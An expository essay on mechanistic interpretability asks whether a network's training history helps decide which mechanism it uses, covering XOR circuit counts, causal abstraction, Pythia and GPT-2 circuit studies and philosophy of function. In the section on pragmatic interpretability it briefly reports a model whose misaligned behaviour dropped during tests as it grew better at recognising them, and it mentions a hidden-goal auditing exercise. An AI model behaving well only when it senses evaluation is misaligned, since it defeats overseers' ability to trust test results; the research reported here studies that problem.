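# Training history as evidence for which mechanism a neural network uses

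## Why one trained network can fit several explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network and how they produce its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people design the procedure by which a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore start with a finished network and work backwards to a mechanism, which is the internal computation that produces a behaviour, described as parts and their interactions. Often, more than one mechanism is consistent with their tests on the finished network. Some researchers have looked for further evidence in the record of how the network changed as it learned, and Barez and colleagues count this developmental approach among the field's six research orientations.

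### Networks, circuits and ablation

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, an algorithm runs the network on some examples, computes the loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs were) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

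The simplest networks discussed here are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Language models are transformers, which alternate layers of attention heads with MLP layers. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Heads and MLP layers take their input from a running total called the residual stream and add their output to it, so a component can affect any component in a later layer. Researchers represent these connections as a graph, with an edge wherever one component can use another's output. GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has about 32,500 edges.

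A circuit is a subset of these components, or of the edges between them, that researchers say carries out a mechanism. They test the claim by ablation, which means removing or replacing some component's activity and seeing what changes. The circuit passes if it reproduces the behaviour on its own and the network fails without it.

The result of removing neurons' activity can depend on what replaces it. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, and set them to zero while the model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one fell by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed that preference, and neither did replacing the original 12 activations with their values from other capital questions. The picked neurons supplied a nearly constant signal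 that the answer depended on, and Yavuz found no sign that they held information specific to Paris.

### Counting every explanation in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network's behaviour can meet the criteria used in interpretability research. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Similarly, they call an interpretability method non-identifiable if its standards do not distinguish between two incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. They trained MLPs so small that they could list every candidate explanation, using Boolean functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

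The researchers searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they ran every sub-network on its own and kept those that reproduced the full network's answers perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. A reading counted only if computing with the neurons and then translating into 0s and 1s gave the same result as translating first and then applying the gates. In the algorithm-first search, they wrote down logical formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could compute each intermediate step. They tested these matches causally, by overwriting a neuron with the activation it takes on a different input and checking that the network's output changed exactly as the formula predicted.

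One XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each. The algorithm-first search on that network tested only two formulas, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate also had multiple explanations.

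### A case worked by hand

One circuit from the paper's appendix is small enough to check by hand. It computes XOR of inputs A and B with two neurons in the first hidden layer, two in the second, and an output neuron. Méloux and colleagues list 24 valid interpretations of it. Each interpretation depends on a choice of thresholds, because a neuron's activation is a real number and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as 1. The first neuron has three levels of activation, so there are two different places to put its threshold.

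| Inputs A, B | XOR | First neuron's activation | Read with a cut at −0.003 | Read with a cut at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | between the cuts | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes NAND ("not both") with the lower cut and NOR ("neither") with the higher cut. The second neuron has the same pattern and allows the same choice.

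If the first neuron computes NAND and the second computes NOR, then the third neuron, with a cut at 0.151, is 1 whenever NAND implies NOR, and the output neuron negates the third. On inputs 0, 0, both first-layer neurons are 1, so the implication holds and the output is 0. On 0, 1 or 1, 0, the first is 1 and the second is 0, so the implication fails and the output is 1. On 1, 1, both are 0, and the output is 0 because an implication with a false premise counts as true. These outputs match XOR, and the fourth neuron plays no part in this explanation.

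Another of the 24 readings keeps the first layer as it was. The fourth neuron, with a cut at 0.987, is now 1 when the first neuron is 1 and the second is 0. That is already XOR, so the output neuron copies it and the third neuron is unused. Both readings are correct on all four inputs and consistent at every neuron, but the answer passes through a different neuron in each. In another reading, the first two neurons swap roles and the formula stays the same. Several others differ only in a gate's output for input combinations it never receives.

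### The same problem in pretrained language models

Toy networks might be a special case, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't settle this. Three papers from 2026 study the same question in pretrained language models, where nobody can list every candidate explanation.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-2 on a standard task, indirect object identification. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The researchers searched for a small set of edges that could do the task with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first set. The two resulting circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each scored 100%. They had 96 edges in common, or 4.1% of their union, which is close to the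 overlap expected by chance. The researchers then collected 20 good circuits for the task, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking as the collection grew.

The paper concludes that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation. The experiment supports the weaker claim that the model contains several sub-networks that can each solve the task alone. The optimiser could choose freely among 32,500 edges and was rewarded for avoiding the first solution, so it could have assembled a sub-network that the intact model doesn't rely on. The removal test is some evidence against this, since accuracy fell to about 46% without either circuit, roughly what guessing between two names would give.

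Yavuz tested small sets of neurons on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King (Scar). Overwriting 12 chosen neurons with their activations from the one-step question, who the main character is, pushed the model towards "Simba". Yavuz then measured the effect of overwriting each of the 4,096 subsets of the 12. The smallest subset that flipped the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. Subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer alone in 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This is a pilot by a single author, who inferred these flips from the model's scores for the two answers and did not check the non-overlapping subsets by generating text. Such subsets were also much more common where the model's initial confidence was low (13 of 15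 cases, against 4 of 13), so part of the effect may be that low-confidence answers are easy to change.

Different circuits can still perform the same computation, however. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and varied how common the tokens in the prompts were. Each prompt has five random tokens, a target token, ten distractors and then the same five tokens again, and the model must produce the target. To do this, models rely heavily on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The researchers built prompts from four token-frequency bands plus a mixed control, and ran an automatic circuit search three times on each of these five sets. This gave 75 circuits across five Pythia models.

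The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, circuits for different bands had on average only 37% of their combined edges in common. But two searches on the same band agreed on just 39%, so most of the variation came from the search itself. The functional tests showed almost no specialisation either:

- Edges that the search had selected for one band only, when added to the edges common to all conditions, raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
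- Edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% or more of the missing accuracy in every model but the smallest.

A null result like this could mean that the tests cannot detect a difference, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two separate routes to an answer, one by copying from the prompt and one from memory. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the routes used different components, the same procedure did distinguish them, since edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other. However, the study compared connections between whole components, so it would have missed a difference between token positions or between features inside a component.

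### Disagreements and redescriptions

These results include two situations that call for different treatment. In the first, two explanations predict different outcomes for an experiment that nobody has run. For example, one reading of the XOR circuit says the answer travels through the third neuron, and another says it travels through the fourth. An experiment could run the network on 0, 1 and replace the third neuron's activation with its activation from 1, 1, leaving everything else alone. The output should flip from 1 to 0 if the answer travels through the third neuron and stay at 1 if it travels through the fourth. If both neurons contribute, the output may land somewhere in between, and then neither reading is right. Both readings passed the consistency check only because that check never overwrites any activations.

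In other cases the explanations predict the same result for every possible experiment and differ only as descriptions. Among 56 formulas for XOR, four passed the causal test on that same example network. One amounts to "not both, and at least one" and another to "not (both or neither)". These are equivalent by De Morgan's law, and they use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two formulas are related in the same way, so the four formulas give only two distinct explanations. Descriptions can also differ in level. One researcher may describe what each head copies and another the matrix arithmetic that does the copying, and both can be right. Méloux and colleagues set such cases aside by comparing only explanations with the same goal and the same kind of simplification, though they mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit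 different entities but yield identical predictions.

An observation favours one explanation over another when it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. So if two explanations give every possible observation the same probability, no evidence can favour either one, whether it comes from training or from ablations. Someone could add to one explanation a claim about how the mechanism arose, and the training record would be evidence about that claim, but the two explanations would then no longer agree on every observation.

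If GPT-2 has two redundant circuits that can each do a task, it is true of both that they can do it, and the two explanations don't conflict. They conflict when someone calls one circuit *the* mechanism, because that implies the testable claim that the intact model depends on that circuit and not on the other.

For the XOR circuit, overwriting a neuron is quicker than studying how the network learned. There is more reason to study training when experiments on the finished network are hard to run or interpret, as in the dispute over rival algorithms for modular addition (addition on a clock face).

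### What a training history consists of

A complete training history includes the initial weights, the training data and their order, the settings of the training algorithm, the loss at each step, and a series of checkpoints. The checkpoints are the most useful part because each is a working network, so a researcher can run the same ablation or circuit search on every one and plot the results against the training step. Evidence about a mechanism from such comparisons is developmental evidence. It has gaps where the checkpoints are far apart, and it describes only one run. To learn what would have happened under different conditions, a researcher has to train again with something changed.

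Researchers save their own checkpoints of small networks, but for language models they mostly depend on developers to publish them. The research group EleutherAI publishes checkpoints for its Pythia models. It also publishes their tokenizer and training text, so Bayat Makou and colleagues could measure how often each token appeared in the training text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Tigges and colleagues, who used Pythia's checkpoints to follow circuits for indirect object identification and other tasks through 300 billion tokens of training. The algorithm stayed stable, while the individual components that carried it out changed.

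## The view that only the finished network counts

Someone could reply that training history has no bearing on which explanation is correct. It shows how the weights got their values, but running the network takes only the values. Suppose two training runs with different data ended at identical weights. The two networks would give the same answer to every prompt and respond in the same way to every ablation, so it is hard to see how they could use different mechanisms.

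As an argument, this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A network's architecture and weights determine its output on every input, and also its output after any change to its internal activations.
2. An explanation of a network's mechanism is a claim about those outputs, so they alone decide whether it is correct.

On this view, if two networks have the same architecture and weights, any explanation that is correct for one is correct for the other, whatever their training histories.

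The premise about weights is close to a mathematical fact, but the premise about explanations is a philosophical position that holds only for some of the questions people ask about networks.

### What the weights settle

*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a paper on how language models compensate for ablations, treats a transformer as a causal model in which each activation is a variable computed from earlier activations by a fixed function. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant and running everything else as before. None of these functions takes the training history as an input, so the weights determine the result of every such intervention, whether or not anyone has run it. Even the network's response to further training depends on its history only through its weights, provided the training algorithm keeps no state from earlier training.

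"Output" has to mean the model's probabilities for the next token, because sampled text also depends on random numbers. The result of an ablation can also depend on what replaces the component's activation, as it did in Yavuz's experiment. A common replacement is the component's average activation over some dataset. If that dataset is the network's own training data, two networks with identical weights and different training histories could give different results. A defender of the view can say that these are two different experiments, and that each would give the same result on both networks. That seems right, but it means the weights determine the result of an ablation only once someone has specified the replacement.

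Separate training runs almost never end at the same weights. The argument still holds, because anyone can make a second network with the same weights by copying the file, but its use is limited. Researchers more often have two networks with different weights and similar behaviour, and to decide whether these share a mechanism they need a standard that ignores some differences in weights.

### Correctness without training

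The most developed standard of this kind is causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a simple algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network whose low-level details people know but cannot understand. Roughly, they require that intervening on a step of the algorithm have the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the network.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input is two pairs of bits, and the answer is yes if the bits match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then checks whether the two results agree.

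The example also has a small network with hand-written weights. Two neurons in its first hidden layer compute the positive parts of x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. Both are 0 if the first pair matches; otherwise one of them is 1. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair. Let p be 1 if the first pair differs and 0 otherwise, and define q the same way for the second pair. The rest of the network computes |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q, and a result of zero or less counts as yes.

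To claim that the network implements the algorithm, a researcher has to say where each step happens. Here, the check on the first pair corresponds to the first two neurons, and the result is "match" when their activations are equal. The researcher then tests the claim with interchange interventions, the kind of overwriting that Méloux and colleagues used on their XOR networks:

- On the input 0, 0, 0, 0, both pairs match and the answer is yes.
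- The researcher overwrites the first two neurons with their activations from 0, 1, 0, 0, where the first pair differs.
- The algorithm now has "differ" for the first pair and "match" for the second, so it predicts no.
- In the network, p becomes 1 and q stays 0. The result is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is above zero, so the answer is no, as predicted.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree on every intervention that the matching covers. In symbols, τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)), where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω translates i into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. This is the consistency check from the XOR circuits, applied to interventions as well as ordinary inputs.

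This standard can reject an algorithm that gives all the right answers. The answer in this task is yes exactly when the number of 1s is even, so another algorithm could read the bits from left to right and track whether the count so far is odd or even. After three bits, the count is even for 0, 0, 0, 0 and odd for 0, 0, 1, 1. But every hidden neuron has the same activation on these two inputs, so the network can't be storing whether the running count is odd or even. The network was never trained, so this conclusion doesn't depend on a training history.

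For larger networks, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions on which the algorithm and the network give the same output. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, a score of 100% means the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score means it does so approximately. The score depends on which interventions the researchers include and how often they use each one. The definitions used by Geiger and colleagues have explicit terms for these choices but none for the network's training history.

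A second choice, how to divide the system into variables, is harder to justify. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another algorithm for the four-bit task, which stores whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer. Changing the stored result for the first pair flips the answer in the original algorithm but doesn't affect the answer in this one. Yet each algorithm translates perfectly into the other, as long as a single intervention on one may count as a combined change to several variables of the other. So the verdict on which algorithm a network uses depends on which operations count as basic, and Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the question of which mappings to allow as open. This is a gap in the standard, but it isn't clear that training history would fill it, because two descriptions that translate into each other this way may not disagree about the network.

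### How a system works and how it came to be

The premise about explanations fits the philosopher Robert Cummins's 1975 account of function, in which a component's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to the circulation of blood, while its thumping noise does not. On this account, a heart that came together by accident would have the same function as any other, whereas the main rival account defines function by history. Similarly, the claim that an attention head's function is to copy earlier tokens means that its copying contributes to some ability of the present network, such as continuing a repeated phrase. Ablation and overwriting directly test that claim.

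Philosophers and biologists also distinguish between explaining how a system works and explaining how it came to be. In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr illustrated this with a warbler that leaves New Hampshire in late August. One explanation is that shortening days and a cold front acted on the bird's physiology. Another is that its ancestors ate insects and would have starved if they had stayed for the winter. Both are correct, but the first explains what triggered the migration and the second explains how the behavior evolved.

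Interpretability researchers often appeal to an interventionist theory of explanation. In the version Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt, explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened otherwise, and making some control possible. Training data also make a difference to what a network becomes, so this theory doesn't favour explanations based only on the finished network. For example, whether a model would have developed induction heads if its training text had contained no repetition is a causal question that examining its weights doesn't answer.

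So the premise holds for how a network works, but not for why it has its mechanism. Someone who thinks only the finished network counts can accept this and give up little. They would be wrong only if training history could change the correct account of how the network works.

Some ordinary descriptions of networks depend on training history. Whether a network has memorised an answer or generalised to it depends partly on whether the example was in its training data. So two networks with identical weights could differ, one recalling an answer and the other working it out for an input it never saw. A defender of the view can reply that "generalising" describes a relation between a network and a dataset, and that both networks take the same steps from input to output. I find this reply hard to fault, but it means the argument doesn't cover some of what people want explained.

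### Prediction and control

Some researchers take the pragmatic stance that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a network for their purposes, and that there is no further question of whether it is the true one. Méloux and colleagues discuss this stance as a way to live with non-identifiability, and trace it to the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein.

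Makelov and colleagues warned that interchange interventions, which overwrite a network's activations, can switch on a dormant pathway that the network doesn't normally use, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that their explanation still allowed prediction and manipulation. This is a good reply if the goal is to control the network, but it is weaker if the goal is to predict what the network does without intervention, because the dormant pathway then plays no part.

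This stance has become more influential in interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and Nanda (2025) discusses the same change in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of activations associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The intervention was useful even though they had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

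The pragmatist variant supports the view less than it might seem to. Although a pragmatist has no reason to study the training record for its own sake, they have no reason to ignore it if it improves prediction.

### Who holds the view

Nobody seems to have defended the view in full. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) come closest in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write that a network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts about it, which means that the properties can't differ unless those facts do. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at every layer, not only the outputs, match the network's own on a given distribution of data. Their definition leaves out training, but they don't argue that training is irrelevant, and they most want to explain how networks generalise.

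Others follow this view without arguing for it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as explaining how trained networks work. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has mostly described the mechanisms networks have learned, and presents how and why those mechanisms form as an opportunity for further work. Geiger and colleagues define correctness without mentioning training, but their definition still allows training to be useful evidence.

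### What investigators can see

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that the weights determine which mechanism a network uses, not that anyone can identify the mechanism by looking at them. For a version of the matching task with three shapes instead of bits, Geiger and colleagues could check a handmade network exhaustively, including 81³ = 531,441 interventions that overwrite both intermediate steps at once. When they trained a network on the same task, looking at its weights gave no insight into whether it used the same algorithm. They needed a search method that rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates, in which the algorithm's variables may line up with the network's.

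Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits Wu and colleagues with scaling that method to large language models. But no method makes an exhaustive check possible in these models. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, different sets of heads to ablate on a single prompt, even with only one replacement value for each head. Geiger, Harding and Icard rightly say that computational tractability is the only limit on experimental access to these networks, but that limit is severe. The experiments that researchers can run are also hard to interpret. Google DeepMind cites self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, as a reason why causal interventions don't give clean information.

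Someone who holds that only the finished network counts has to concede that the training record could be evidence about how experiments nobody has run would turn out. A doctor asks about past illnesses for a similar reason, even though the patient's health depends on the present state of the body. Google DeepMind recommends an exercise that already uses training history as evidence. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal, and a second group, who don't know the goal, try to discover it. Whatever goal the model has is a fact about its current weights, but the first group checks the second group's answer against what they trained the model to do.

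## The view that an explanation must fit the training history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who examine only the finished network will struggle to tell a useful explanation from an appealing one. The title is her name for methods that ignore how a model reached its final state.

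### The comparison with evolution

Saphra writes that for centuries Europeans believed a cuckoo's egg honoured the nesting bird, who could show Christian hospitality by feeding her guest more eagerly than her own evicted chicks. Darwin's work on brood parasites in 1859 cast doubt on this story, and people who knew how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved could see that the host was its victim. Saphra quotes the biologist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she says that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, a classic training algorithm.

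The two accounts of the host bird describe the same behaviour but explain its origin differently. The example therefore does not address the behaviour's mechanism, such as which sights and sounds make the host bring food.

Saphra compares some claims about mechanisms to just-so stories, which make up a cause for a trait when people don't know how it arose, as in "How the Leopard Got His Spots". She thinks language researchers do this when they find attention patterns that resemble grammar, or neurons that respond to one concept, and assume that the model uses them. Ablation can help, but she gives two reasons not to rely on it alone. Researchers can often make only slight changes to specific units, which may miss interactions between features. The changes also put the network in unfamiliar conditions, where it may behave erratically whether or not the altered part matters to its usual strategy.

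She then takes from evolutionary biology four ways that a structure can mislead someone who sees only the end result:

- It may have lost its original function, like the human tailbone.
- It may depend on something that developed earlier, as a complex eye depends on an earlier ability to sense light.
- It may have competed with something else, as when an animal with a strong sense of smell relies less on its eyes and loses visual acuity.
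- It may be a side effect, like the junk DNA that makes up most of the genome without influencing the body.

As in the tailbone and junk DNA cases, a structure in the finished network may do nothing useful. Saphra mentions neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class and look essential, although classifiers perform better when researchers prevent such neurons from forming. An ablation might also reveal that a structure is useless, but the training record gives researchers a reason to check. The other two cases explain how a structure came to have its present form, which need not change an account of what it does.

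Saphra uses an example from grammar to show how training history can help choose between explanations. Language models often represent two words more similarly if the words are close together in a sentence's syntax tree. This could mean that the model builds up sentences hierarchically, or only that such words, like "football" and "match", often occur together. Saphra is more confident in the hierarchical explanation for some models because they learn local patterns first, and learn long-distance dependencies more easily when they can build them on short, familiar phrases. A model that tracked only which words occur together would be less likely to learn this way. This evidence is moderate because it concerns how the models learned, while the claim is about how they represent sentences afterwards.

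### Were some runs just slower?

The essay's main example comes from a paper Saphra co-wrote, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). Juneja, Bansal and colleagues trained the same pretrained language model, BERT, many times to classify text, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence implies another. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that relies only on shared words would label both as implied. Models from different runs can score similarly on ordinary test examples but vary widely on sentence pairs designed to defeat such shortcuts.

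The researchers then looked at the loss between pairs of models. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models and L is the loss, the barrier between them is the largest value of

L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

for α between 0 and 1. This is how far the loss rises above a straight line drawn between the two models' own losses. If both models had a loss of 0.4 and the loss peaked at 0.6 between them, the barrier would be 0.2. Juneja and colleagues grouped models by the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, using ordinary examples only. One group tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, and the other was sensitive to its structure. There were high barriers between the groups, which suggested that different runs had entered different basins, or regions of low loss.

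However, the shortcut group might have been an earlier stage that every model passes through. In that case, its members would have joined the better group with enough training, and the groups would show only that some runs were slower than others. To check this, the researchers used checkpoints to track models on a second task, spotting duplicate questions. Models in the middle of either group moved closer to its centre as training continued, while some shortcut models near the boundary drifted towards the better group. Slowness may therefore explain the borderline models but not the central ones, at least over the length of training the researchers used.

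This is good evidence about why the runs ended differently. It adds little evidence about what any one model does, because the specially designed sentence pairs had already shown which models relied on shared words. The researchers could also have tested the explanation that some runs were slower by training the finished models for longer.

### What Saphra concedes

The essay's proposal is milder than its title. Saphra asks researchers who analyse a finished model to repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints and see whether their explanation still makes sense. She says explicitly that some claims need no history. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution, and researchers can show that a neuron activates in the presence of some property by studying the finished model. (Her list of obvious functions also includes brains as refrigerators,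 a joke about how wrong the obvious answer can be.)

She also says that observing training alone can't establish causes. Biologists who study antibiotic resistance expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for a natural experiment, and she thinks that claims based on training records may also need to be confirmed by experiment.

In the Quanta interview, she says most interpretability research addresses how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. She also thinks training can help answer the "how" question. If shutting off a neuron makes a model worse at French, the neuron may just interact strongly with the rest of the model. But if a structure is responsible for an ability, you might expect the two to arise together. She cites a language model in which an internal structure formed just before the model's grammar improved.

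### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, extend the argument to AI research in general in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. The title refers to film crews who leave problems for post-production, as the authors think AI developers do when they train a misbehaving model further to suppress the behaviour. They want researchers to ask "why did the model develop this behavior?" Explaining a model's response to a particular input has uses, they accept, such as regulatory compliance, but they consider it fundamentally limited as science. They argue that an account of a training process applies to any model the process produces, not only to one set of weights.

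They apply this criticism to circuits. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether it also exists in a larger version, in a model trained from a different random seed, or earlier in training. The complaint is fair, but comparing finished models would settle the first two questions. The argument from generality is a reason to study many models, and checkpoints are only one way to get them.

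Biderman and colleagues propose three abilities as signs of progress. The first is predicting a property of a model before training ends, and ideally before it begins. Researchers can already do this for loss, using scaling laws that forecast a model's final loss from its size and training compute. The second is intervening when a run is going wrong, for instance by changing the data before a model memorises sensitive text. The third and hardest is designing a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property. Nobody can yet do this for the proportion of women that an image generator shows in a given profession, since matching the training data to the desired proportion isn't enough.

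The paper treats these abilities as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, because someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a training recipe by trying enough settings, without knowing why it works. Prediction also doesn't always require history. In the paper's example, Darwin examined an orchid with a nectar spur almost 30 cm long in 1862 and predicted that a moth existed with a proboscis long enough to reach the nectar. He inferred this from the flower's present anatomy and its need for a pollinator. Others found the moth more than four decades later.

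The paper answers four objections:

- Some people think large experiments, benchmarks and fixes are enough as long as systems keep improving. The authors agree that these methods work, but say that they don't let anyone anticipate failures and that success at one scale is a poor guide to the next.
- Others think networks are too complex, or training too random, for a theory. The authors reply that partial theories such as scaling laws already make useful predictions, and that genetics deals with random processes statistically.
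- A growing number of people want AI systems to do the research, even if humans can't follow the results. The authors say that this confuses optimisation with understanding.
- Many safety researchers think they can't wait for a deeper theory. The authors accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but blame many recurring failures, such as jailbreaks, on reliance on them.

Someone who believes that a network's weights determine its mechanism could accept all four replies, because they are reasons to study training rather than to doubt a well-tested explanation of a finished model.

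### Functions that depend on history

The philosophy of biology has a more developed version of the idea that history matters to explanation, and it is the main rival to Cummins's account of function. In 1973, Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later based this kind of account on natural selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), they held that a trait gets its function from its past history of selection.

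Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives three reasons to accept a theory of this kind. Such a theory separates functions from lucky accidents. For example, noses help people breathe and hold up glasses, but only helping people breathe is a function. It also explains why a trait exists. Finally, it allows for malfunction, because a broken arm keeps the function its history gave it. On Cummins's account, by contrast, a heart that can't circulate enough blood because it has a hole in it lacks that function.

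If the parts of a neural network have functions in this sense, then the parts of two networks with identical weights could have different functions. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a creature that appears by chance and matches a human molecule for molecule. The book *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses the example alongside theories that ground meaning in evolved functions. Swampman's heart pumps blood, but on the selected-effects theory, pumping isn't its function. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of GPT-2, the resulting network would have heads that copy earlier tokens, but copying would not be their function, because no process had selected them for it. The network would still have the same mechanism as GPT-2.

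People can also identify a thing's function without knowing its history. William Harvey wrote in 1616 that the heart's chief function is to pump blood, more than two centuries before Darwin's theory. Millikan replies that "function" is a theoretical term in modern biology, so her theory need not match what Harvey meant by it. That may save her theory, but in making this reply she concedes that Harvey could find out what hearts do by examining them.

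### Does gradient descent select anything?

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to artificial selection, because weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to persist. It concludes that the trained weights can be seen as encoding the functions the model was selected to perform. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) discusses stochastic gradient descent as a form of selection, and notes the objection that its variation is not completely random. Gradient descent calculates which change would lower the loss and makes it, whereas mutations arise whether or not they help.

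Garson gives a more precise test. He thinks a trait can gain a function without reproducing, as long as it persists because of what it does, in competition or cooperation with others in a population. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but they don't have functions, because one rock's survival doesn't usually affect another's. Connections in the brain can pass the test. If one of a kitten's eyes is covered from birth, connections from the open eye displace those from the covered eye. This doesn't happen if both eyes are covered, so the cause must be competition and not just disuse. Garson thinks that Hebb's rule, by which neurons that are active together become more strongly linked, doesn't create functions by itself, because no connection loses out to another.

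By this test, ordinary gradient descent doesn't obviously count as selection. Each step overwrites the weights of a single network without choosing among rival versions. Strengthening a useful connection looks more like Hebb's rule than like the example of the kitten's eyes.

Parts of a network can compete, however. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied networks learning modular addition, which represent numbers as positions on circles. The circles differ in frequency, meaning how many times the numbers wrap around. Many frequencies were present at the start but only a few survived, and those with stronger initial signals and gradients were more likely to do so. Linear differential equations inspired by models of competing species described the process well. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that frequencies also compete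 within each neuron. Which frequency wins depends on its initial size and how misaligned its phases are. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, later removes the others.

This resembles Garson's kind of selection, but much of the outcome depends on a head start. If several frequencies would have worked equally well, the network may have circles because they reduce the loss, but luck partly determines which circles it has. A selected-effects account could explain what the circles are for without explaining why the network uses one frequency rather than another.

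It is also hard to say what training selects for. Toads evolved a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving things, which helps them catch flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that if all and only flies fit that description, selection can't settle whether the state's function is to detect flies or small, dark, moving things. A similar problem arises for two mechanisms that give the same answers on all the training data. They have the same loss there, so knowing that training selected for low loss doesn't tell us which one the network has. Their gradients may still differ, which could favour one of them, but finding out would require studying the training process in detail.

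### The strong claim and the weak claim

Barez and colleagues distinguish research that tries to explain learning from research that uses learning to answer questions about the model. The same distinction helps to separate two claims. The strong claim is that an explanation of a network is incomplete or wrong if it omits the network's training history, and the weak claim is that it is wrong if it contradicts that history.

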